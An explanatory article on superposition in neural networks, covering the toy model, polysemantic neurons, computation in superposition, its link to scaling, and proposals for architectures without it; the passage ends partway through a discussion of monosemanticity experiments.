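# Can superposition be removed from neural networks, and should architectures be designed without it?

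## What superposition is, and three ways of dealing with it

Superposition is the way a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. Overlap lets a small network represent many rare features, but it also makes the network hard to read, because the individual numbers inside it don't each correspond to a single feature. This is one of the main obstacles for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, and some researchers would like to build networks without superposition. Nobody knows yet whether that can be done without making the networks much worse.

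### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. One can picture them as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

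Most current language models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, a transformer carries one long vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single token. Each MLP layer has an inner vector that is longer than the residual stream, and it applies the activation function to each entry of that vector separately.

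Because the activation function acts on each entry of an MLP layer separately, those entries are special directions, and features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of directions a privileged basis and uses the word "neuron" only for its members. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights around it to match without changing what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry of the residual stream to mean anything.

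Features don't have to sit on single entries, and the usual assumption is that each one has its own direction. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. To read a feature, one measures how far the activation vector extends along the feature's direction (a dot product). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. The notion of a feature is also somewhat loose. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and tentatively used one in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron.

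### The toy model

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. In 2022 it was unclear whether trained networks use these extra directions, because nobody knows the true list of features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, therefore built a network small and artificial enough that they knew all its features.

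The input x consists of n numbers, each of them a feature. Every feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the small space. So h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each feature's direction. The bias b then adds a learned number to each of these dot products before the ReLU. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over the data, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

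Whenever Wᵢ and Wⱼ are not at right angles, activity in feature j shifts the readout of feature i. This error is interference. In a version of the network without the ReLU, interference makes superposition a losing move every time. Up to details, that network minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the left-hand sum rewards representing features and the right-hand sum punishes overlap, whatever its sign. The best solution gives the m most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest.

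The ReLU can remove interference between features. Suppose only feature j is active and its direction points away from that of feature i. The readout of i is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct because i is inactive. Negative overlap therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Positive overlap still does, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which follows the same set-up, accordingly identifies it as the harmful kind. But a negative bias can cancel small amounts of positive overlap too.

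Elhage and colleagues trained the network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it behaved like the version without a ReLU, giving the two most important features perpendicular directions and leaving out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and still left out the least important one. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

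### The pentagon by hand

We can check the pentagon on paper. It has five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart and labelled A to E in order around the circle. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for two arrows that aren't neighbours. Setting every bias to −0.309 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

When only A is active, at strength 1, its readout is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours B and E get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and C and D get negative values, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network outputs the right feature, at somewhat reduced strength, and no false ones.

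When two neighbouring features, A and B, are active at once, each one's readout gains 0.309 from the other. This exactly offsets the bias, so both come out as 1.0. If A and C are active instead, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU sets to 0. B, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.309 from each and ends up at 0.309 after the bias.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
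|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a bad failure, in which two real features are lost and the network outputs one that isn't there. Whether this is an acceptable tradeoff depends on how often it happens.

Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the others. A network that gives its two dimensions to two features and drops the other three makes an error each time one of the three appears, so its losses are proportional to p. In the pentagon, the bad failures need two particular features at the same time, which has probability p² for each pair, and five of the ten pairs are of the bad kind. With p = 0.1, a thousand inputs contain about 300 appearances of the dropped features, against about 50 bad collisions in the pentagon. With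 p = 0.01 the figures are 30 and one half. (This ignores the inputs with three or more active features, which are rarer still.)

The pentagon also causes errors without collisions. A lone feature that should come out as 1 comes out as 0.691, and this happens at a rate proportional to p. The squared error is about 0.095, compared with 1 for a feature the network has dropped. Training reduces the error further by lengthening the arrows. With arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature at full strength comes out as 1, but one with a strength below 0.309 still comes out as 0.

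The same reasoning works for any number of features. Inputs with exactly k active features enter the average loss with weight pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so as p shrinks, inputs with at most one active feature dominate, and overlap does little damage on those. But the number of recoverable features is limited. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which implies that m must be at least some constant times n·p·log(1/p). For a given p, the number of recoverable features therefore grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Rarer features allow more features per dimension.

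A feature can also get less space, or none, because it is rare. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features arranged in a pentagon and made one rarer than the others. The pentagon deformed to give that feature less space, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution jumped to one that dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Throughout their experiments, the best solution switched abruptly between leaving a feature out, having it share dimensions, and giving it a dimension of its own. This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes to remove superposition, since it suggests that under some conditions superposition is completely absent and not merely small.

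The model is artificial, but its basic results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them independently. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the regimes look different with other activation functions, an early hint that design choices matter. The model remains useful as a test case with a known answer, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which proposes a way to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, tests its method on it. But the calculation above assumes that features occur independently, and real features are surely correlated in many ways. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, training tended to place them at right angles, and features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks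 but were much less sure that the pentagons would.

### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and rotated features

Long before the toy model, people studying individual neurons had noticed that many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a vision network responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one feature is called monosemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a few months before the toy model, distinguishes polysemanticity, which can be observed, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about why polysemanticity occurs.

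Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. The toy model shows this too. In a variant with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common. As features became rarer, some neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did.

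Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, and that in the neurons' values before the activation function, one feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions are rotated relative to them. Something similar may occur in practice. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

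So a network without superposition could still have neurons that nobody can interpret individually. It would be easier to analyse, because the right rotation would line each feature up with its own axis, but someone would have to find that rotation.

Even if every neuron in an MLP's hidden layer represents exactly one feature, the residual stream can still have superposition. The hidden layer is usually much wider than the residual stream, so if each neuron wrote a different feature to the stream, the stream would have to hold more features than it has dimensions. Anyone who claims to have removed superposition therefore has to specify which part of the network they removed it from.

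### Whether language models do this

There is good but indirect evidence that large language models use superposition. Text contains many rare features. For example, language models store information about people of modest prominence, probably more of them than the models have neurons, and each may come up less than once in a million tokens. The toy model packs features most densely under these conditions. It also predicts that polysemantic neurons should become more common as features become rarer. In InceptionV1, a well-studied vision network, they are more common in the later layers, which detect more specific and so presumably rarer things. More recently, researchers have trained auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models and obtained millions of features, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons.

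None of this evidence is conclusive. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, as the rotated features show. And according to Barez and colleagues, methods like sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition. They conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". That seems right, though the hypothesis is well supported, and most research on how to deal with superposition assumes it is true.

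### Three strategies

Why deal with it at all? The motive that Elhage and colleagues give is safety. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, it would help a great deal to have a complete list of the features it represents, and then to check which of them take part in which computations. In a network with one feature per neuron, the list of neurons is the list of features. With superposition there is no such list to start from. They count any method that produces one as a solution to superposition, and they describe three ways to get there. (*Softmax Linear Units*, which tested an activation function meant to discourage superposition, had named only two.)

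One way is to train models that have no superposition. In the toy model, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations is enough to remove superposition, but it raises the error. Elhage and colleagues also tried training the model against adversarial inputs, small changes to the input chosen to do the most harm. This reduced superposition, but to eliminate it they had to allow changes 80% as large as the input. They expected that removing superposition from real networks with a fixed number of neurons would greatly reduce performance, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. However, they noted that computation is what limits a model in practice, and that in some designs idle neurons use little computation. Such a design might make it practical to give each feature its own neuron.

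Another way is to train an ordinary model and work out the feature directions afterwards. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but it makes the analysis harder. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The features found are not parts of the network in the way neurons are, so a description in terms of features does not directly describe the network's components. The computation could also be very large. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of activations for millions of neurons across billions of tokens, which the method would have to factor into something perhaps a thousand times wider. Finally, interference raises the loss during training, which discourages superposition, but that pressure is gone once training ends, and the analyst has to work with however much superposition is left.

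The remaining option is to combine the two by changing the model so that it has less superposition, or superposition that is easier to decode, and then extracting the features. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the error, because training settles on the amount of superposition that minimises the error, and the error curve is flat at a minimum. The argument covers only small reductions, so we can't infer from it how steeply the error rises with larger ones.

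## The argument that competence depends on superposition

The argument for keeping superposition starts from Elhage and colleagues' proposal that an ordinary dense network is a noisy imitation of a much larger sparse one. In the larger network, every feature has its own neuron, and only a few neurons are active on any input. Suppose a language model has a width of 4,096 and text contains a million features worth representing. The model can imitate a network a million neurons wide if features are allowed to overlap, though this causes some interference. Without overlap, it can represent only 4,096 features and loses the other 99.6%. On this view, banning superposition amounts to shrinking the model by a factor of more than two hundred.

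For competence to depend on superposition, a network must be able to store many more features than it has dimensions, and must compute with them while they overlap. The storage is well established. Mathematicians have proved that such computation is possible, but it is much less clear that trained networks do it.

### How much room overlap creates

Take ν arrows of length 1 in a space of m dimensions, with ν larger than m. Some of them must overlap, and there is a limit to how small the overlaps can be. Write the dot product of every pair into a square table with ν rows and ν columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes) add up to ν. At most m of them differ from zero, because the arrows lie in m dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues then add up to at least ν²/m, and the squares of all the table's entries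 have the same total. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) remaining entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this average, so

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ κ = √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, κ is about 0.016. It would be nearly the same for ten million, because κ approaches 1/√m as ν grows, and 1/√4096 is 1/64. Random directions do almost as well on average, with a typical overlap of 1/64, although the worst pair among a million would overlap by about 0.11.

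These small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 100 random directions are active at unit strength, each adds an error of about 1/64, with a random sign, to the reading of any other feature. Because the errors are independent, their variances add, so the total noise on one reading is about √100/64, or 0.16.

Whether that noise is too high depends on how the network uses the reading. Suppose it treats a feature as active when the reading exceeds one half. An inactive feature is then mistaken for an active one only if the noise reaches 3.2 standard deviations. Among a million inactive features, this would happen about 700 times, compared with 100 features that really are active. With only ten features active, the noise falls to 0.05 and there would be almost no false alarms. The width would have to rise to about 9,000 to reduce the expected number of false alarms to one with a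 hundred features active.

Reading combinations of features takes still more room. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, considered a code with random directions and gave every pair of features its own threshold unit, which should switch on only when both features are active. They worked out how wide the code must be for the units to be right. With k features active out of m, and k growing much more slowly than m, the answer lies between 2 and 16 times k·log m. The exact multiple depends on where the thresholds lie and on whether one requires the average number of errors to vanish or only requires that errors be unlikely. For 100 active features out of a million, their formulas give roughly 21,000 to 29,000 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, the most favourable formula allows about 25 active features. (The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large numbers, so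 these are rough figures.)

So overlap lets a network represent many more features, provided that few are active at once. The number active at once in a real language model is uncertain.

### Loss and model width

The best evidence that the extra room from superposition matters is how loss falls as models get wider. Larger language models have lower loss, and the relation is close to a power law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition is an important cause of this.

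They start from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and change the data. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, which is much higher for some features than for others. An active feature takes a random strength between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input.

Liu and colleagues introduced a way to set the amount of superposition directly, using weight decay, a term in the training rule that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the toy model, weight decay shrinks the arrows of rare features to zero, and the network keeps only the common features, with little overlap. Liu and colleagues also ran it with a negative sign, in a form that pushes every arrow towards length 1, so that all the features stay in and overlap. They counted a feature as represented if its arrow was longer than one half. The number of represented features was of the same order as the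 number of dimensions with positive weight decay, while nearly all features were represented with negative weight decay. This lets researchers compare networks of the same width, trained on the same data, with weak or strong superposition.

The largest runs had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and their feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

With weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. In the ideal case, a network of width m represents the m most common features perfectly and leaves out the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features. If the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies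 do.

With strong superposition, the loss was lower at the same width m and fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width about halved it. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when the frequencies followed an exponential, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they followed a straight line.

The explanation is geometric. The interference between features i and j is proportional to Wᵢ·Wⱼ, and the loss contains its square. Overlaps are typically about 1/√m, so their squares are about 1/m, whatever the frequencies are. In the trained toy models, the m²/2 or so most common features had arrows longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to κ². The rarer features had shorter arrows and overlapped more. If frequencies fall off steeply enough, the rare features dominate the loss, and the exponent changes. The exponent that fits the experiments is the larger of 1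 and 2(α − 1), so the 1/m law holds up to α = 1.5. Making more features active at once raised the loss in proportion but didn't change the exponent.

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the model's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token, in place of W. The mean squared overlap of its rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, which is within the range where the toy model predicts 1/m. Finally, they measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

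L = C/m^a + a remainder that doesn't depend on model size

with a single exponent a for all four families. It came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From the published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The agreement is impressive for such a simple model, but there are several gaps, most of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They haven't solved the toy model mathematically, so the rule for the exponent is an observation. They don't know why language models end up with strong superposition without any negative weight decay. They didn't study how loss falls with more data or longer training. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it leaves out any loss that comes from processing the text rather than representing it. In the four families, wider models are also deeper, so a fit against width can't separate the two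 effects. Liu and colleagues argue that in a well-proportioned model the losses from processing and representation should be about equal, so that both would fall as 1/m. This is plausible, but they don't measure it separately. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

Using tokens as features also makes the result weaker than it looks. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and these models have at most several thousand dimensions, so the rows of the last matrix have to overlap in any model that can tell its tokens apart. That overlap doesn't show whether neurons inside the MLP layers each represent many features. An exponent near 1 could also have another cause. The paper cites an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/m because many units do the same job with independent noise, though it suggests that this applies mainly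 to networks with more capacity than they need. The study also compares weak and strong superposition only in the toy model, and didn't train a language model with weak superposition to see how much worse it would be.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should encourage superposition. They point to nGPT, a transformer design that keeps its weight rows and hidden vectors at length 1 and trains faster than usual, and suggest that it works for the same reason as their negative weight decay. Other explanations of the speed-up are possible.

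### Computing with shared neurons

The toy models above only copy their input, but a language model also has to derive new features from old ones, such as whether a text is both in French and about law. The simplest such step is the AND of two features, each of which is 0 or 1. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons.

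Hänni, Mendel and colleagues found a way to do it with far fewer neurons, as long as few inputs are active at once (*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, 2024). For illustration, their construction might have 1,000 inputs, three of them active, and 16,000 neurons.

The construction first connects each neuron to each input with probability 1/20, always with weight 1, and gives every neuron a bias of −1. Each neuron is then connected to about 50 inputs, and its output is positive only when at least two of them are active. Any two inputs share about 16,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 40 neurons, and averaging the outputs of these 40 neurons shows whether both inputs are active.

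If both inputs in the pair are active, each of the 40 neurons outputs at least 2 − 1 = 1. One in twenty is also connected to the third active input and outputs 2, so the average is about 1.05. If only one input in the pair is active, a neuron outputs 0 unless it is also connected to one of the other two active inputs. About one in ten is, so the average is about 0.10. If neither is active, a neuron outputs 0 unless it is connected to at least two of the three active inputs, and the average is below 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the other two. Every neuron is polysemantic and helps compute about 1,200 different ANDs, and the simple design uses 31 times as many neurons.

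The advantage grows with size. Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. Errors build up when many such layers are chained, so they placed an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. A network of width d can then imitate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5, even a very deep one.

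They also proved that an untrained layer with random weights already contains all the pairwise ANDs in a form that a suitable linear readout can recover. Finding a feature in a layer's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, which is awkward for interpretability.

Computing every possible pair is an unusual task, though. A trained network needs particular combinations, and its weights have to select them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute m′ chosen ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

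Their construction for the common case, in which no input takes part in too many ANDs, gives each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The layer first approximately decodes the overlapping inputs. It then adds both inputs of each AND onto the neurons of that AND's channel and subtracts 1, so that after the ReLU the channel is active only if both inputs were. Because channels overlap, some activity leaks between them. Averaging over each channel reduces this leakage, and a further threshold removes it before the results go to the next layer as a new overlapping code. The construction uses on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and m′·log² m′ parameters.

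Adler and Shavit also proved that no network can do much better. Different choices of ANDs require different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to specify which ANDs were chosen, which takes on the order of m′·log m′ bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and each layer's matrix is n by n, then n must be at least on the order of √(m′·log m′). The argument doesn't depend on the activation function, and it holds even if the network is wrong on some fraction of its inputs. It follows that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they could store exponentially many.

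For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are about 4,500 and 20,000 neurons, compared with a million in the simple design.

Superposition does not similarly reduce the number of parameters needed, because the lower bound of m′·log m′ bits holds with or without it. In the simple design, with one neuron per AND, each neuron has two nonzero input weights, and recording which two of the m inputs they come from takes about 2·log₂ m bits. The total for m′ ANDs is already of the same order as the lower bound. Superposition packs the same information into a small dense matrix instead of a large one that is mostly zeros. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes.

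The proofs depend on strong conditions. Adler and Shavit's basic construction allows only two active inputs. Their extension to v active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor that grows as v·2ᵛ, which is more than 10,000 for ten inputs and would cancel the whole saving in the example above. Their sharpest lower bounds also assume that the outputs come in a fixed order. Both sets of results concern features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

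### Whether trained networks compute this way

A proof that good weights exist doesn't tell us whether training finds them. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a network computes in superposition, because there are other ways to do many things with few neurons. Suppose a network has to tell whether a first name and a surname belong together. It could give "Ada" the score 1 and "Lovelace" −1, "Alan" 2 and "Turing" −2, and so on. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of the two scores, and another computes the ReLU of minus the sum. Both neurons output 0 for a correct pair, and one of them outputs a positive number for an incorrect pair. These two neurons can recognise any number of pairs, provided that no name belongs to two of them. But their outputs don't show which correct pair was present, and the network has no overlapping features.

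In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a small trained model that appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. For a while, it seemed to be a clean example of computation in superposition. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.083 per input, and their model had a lower loss when inputs were sparse.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of the model's design. The model assigns each of its 100 inputs a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions aren't exactly at right angles, so each input leaks slightly into the others, and the neurons are trained to correct this leak. Their target is therefore ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that describes the correction.

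Bhagat and colleagues built a simpler model for the same task and varied M. Without M, the model no longer beat the 50-input baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a model with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. Over a range of small values, a larger M gave a greater advantage. The neurons' input and output directions also lay mostly within the 50 dimensions in which M had positive eigenvalues. The advantage seems to come from fitting the linear part of the task, not from computing 100 ReLUs.

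Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from M alone. These beat the baseline but didn't reach the loss of the trained model, so part of its behaviour remains unexplained, which is why the title includes "probably". The result also concerns only one small model. The constructions above show their advantage at large sizes, and 100 inputs with 50 neurons may be too few for any of them to work. The result is still informative, because when the task was clean, training did no better than a model that computes half of the functions and leaves out the rest.

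There is some evidence in the other direction. Adler and Shavit cite a 2025 follow-up they wrote with Dan Alistarh, in which output channels emerged in toy networks trained in the ordinary way. The evidence for language models is thinner. Hänni and colleagues mention experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to the activations had very little effect on the output. A network with error correction would behave like this, but Hänni and colleagues call the result weak evidence.

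### Monosemantic neurons and performance

If superposition helps, one might expect networks with fewer monosemantic neurons to perform better. Two groups have looked at this and reached opposite conclusions.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because a smaller share of their neurons is monosemantic. When they switched off neurons that respond specifically to French text in three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French text rose in each model, but less in the larger ones. They then designed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons. It detects them by measuring how far a neuron's output lies from its average, relative to its usual variation. According to a proof in the paper, simply blocking the high outputs would make the network more monosemantic. The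 method therefore trains the earlier layers to activate these neurons less, and the later layers to function without them. Wang and colleagues report good results on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

The French neurons are weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues take them to be. A larger model may have several neurons for French, each perfectly monosemantic, so losing one would matter less. The score is also high for any neuron that responds rarely and strongly, including one that responds to two unrelated rare features. Training a network not to depend on any single neuron could also help for reasons unrelated to superposition. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, often helps in much the same way.

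Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link between monosemanticity and model size. They used an indirect measure, computed from each neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The two larger GPT-2 models also scored higher than the medium one. Yan and colleagues therefore found no consistent relation, and they point out that models with different training data and methods are hard to compare.

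Yan and colleagues then looked at changes within a single model. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a finished language model further on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. In three versions of GPT-2, this raised the measure of monosemanticity in the earlier layers. Llama 2 has no biases, so they instead measured how dissimilar its activations are for different inputs, and this dissimilarity also rose. They concluded that monosemanticity is worth encouraging, and report that adding a penalty on correlated activations to preference training improved its results.

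This evidence is no stronger. The measure for Llama depends only on the angles between activation vectors. Rotating the whole space preserves those angles but can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones, as in the example of two features at 45° to their neurons, so the measure can't be used to distinguish the two. Preference training raises the measure, but that doesn't show that raising it makes a model better.

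Neither group measured superposition, and their training methods could both help. The dispute therefore provides very little evidence about whether competence depends on superposition.

### Width, weights and compute

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from comparing networks of the same width. This favours superposition, because it saves width. Networks also use other resources, and holding those fixed instead can change the result.

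The toy model of Liu and colleagues is an extreme example of this. With 10,240 features, 1,024 dimensions and strong superposition, its matrix has about 10.5 million weights, nearly all of them nonzero. A network with 10,240 dimensions could give each feature its own dimension and a single nonzero weight. It would copy every feature without error, using about a thousandth as many nonzero weights. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the toy model is meant to test how features fit through a narrow space, and copying them is trivial without that limit. But it shows that superposition helps in the toy model only because the width is limited.

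The AND construction involves real computation and gives a more balanced picture. The table compares the two designs for 1,000 inputs.

| | One neuron per pair | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 499,500 | 16,000 |
| Entries in the full input matrix | 499.5 million | 16 million |
| Nonzero input weights | 999,000 | about 800,000 |
| Weights needed to read off every pair | 499,500 | about 20 million |

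The shared design has 31 times fewer neurons and a full matrix 31 times smaller, but almost as many nonzero input weights. If later layers need every AND separately, it has many more nonzero weights in total, because reading each AND means averaging 40 neurons instead of using one. But with 10,000 inputs, roughly the same 16,000 neurons would still be enough, and the shared design would have about 12 times fewer nonzero input weights. This reduction depends on computing all pairs alike. If a network has to compute particular ANDs, Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to both designs, and neither can store the choice of ANDs in much less space than the other.

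How much compute superposition saves depends on the hardware. Current chips are most efficient at multiplying full matrices, where they spend as much time on a zero as on any other weight. On such a chip, the input step takes 31 times less compute in the shared design. If a chip could skip the zeros without overhead, the two designs would need about the same number of multiplications for that step. In practice, sparse weights are slow to train and run, so superposition has a real advantage today, but because of how chips work rather than anything about learning or language.

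The argument is therefore strong for a dense network of fixed width. Forbidding overlap in such a network limits it to imitating a smaller network. Consistent with this, the first language models with softmax linear units performed worse than ordinary ones of the same size. The argument is much weaker as a claim about competence in general, because none of these results rules out that a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights could do as well with little or no superposition.

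## The argument for designing networks without superposition

If superposition helps mainly because networks are narrow, one response is to build them differently. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues compare a network's architecture to the chip a program runs on. Someone who reverse-engineers a program normally has to accept the chip, but interpretability researchers can also choose the architecture. Nobody had designed the MLP layers of transformers to avoid polysemantic neurons, so in 2022 there were many plausible changes left to try. Elhage and colleagues suspected that many architectures could perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Researchers could then look for the easier ones and persuade developers to use them. This approach has since become a small branch of the field, and Barez and colleagues give it a section in their survey,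 covering sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention, among other methods.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. They saw no way to understand a layer without breaking its activations down into features that can be studied separately. When each feature has its own neuron, the neurons already provide this breakdown. With superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own. The analyst then has to solve a second learning problem, estimating the feature directions from data, and may get them wrong.

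Wrong or missing features matter most for safety claims. To establish that a model has no feature for recognising when someone is testing it, researchers would have to account for every feature, because a single counterexample would refute the claim. If a model has a million features and an extraction method finds 99% of them, it misses 10,000. Those are probably among the rarest, and could easily include a feature that matters only in unusual situations. A list of single-feature neurons would have no such gaps, but someone would still have to interpret each neuron correctly, and a dangerous behaviour could come from a combination of harmless features without having a neuron of its own.

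Another argument is that if a dense network is a noisy copy of a larger sparse one, researchers could build the larger one directly. It would have many more neurons, each with few connections, and perhaps no more nonzero weights than the dense network. This could fail because training might produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature, or because the sparse connections might make the network perform worse.

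### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested what a network learns when it has plenty of neurons. They generated 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so that about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers. The network took these numbers as input and was trained to recover all 512 features using a hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The features overlap in the input, but the hidden layer has enough neurons to separate them.

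The experiment measured monosemanticity by switching on one feature at a time and recording every neuron's response. A neuron counted as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from a single feature.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps that training takes) reached practically the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. The networks had twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the polysemantic ones at low learning rates. They look more like an accident of training. Jermyn and colleagues lean towards the view that the solutions lie in separate basins, meaning that training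 can't move between them without first raising the loss.

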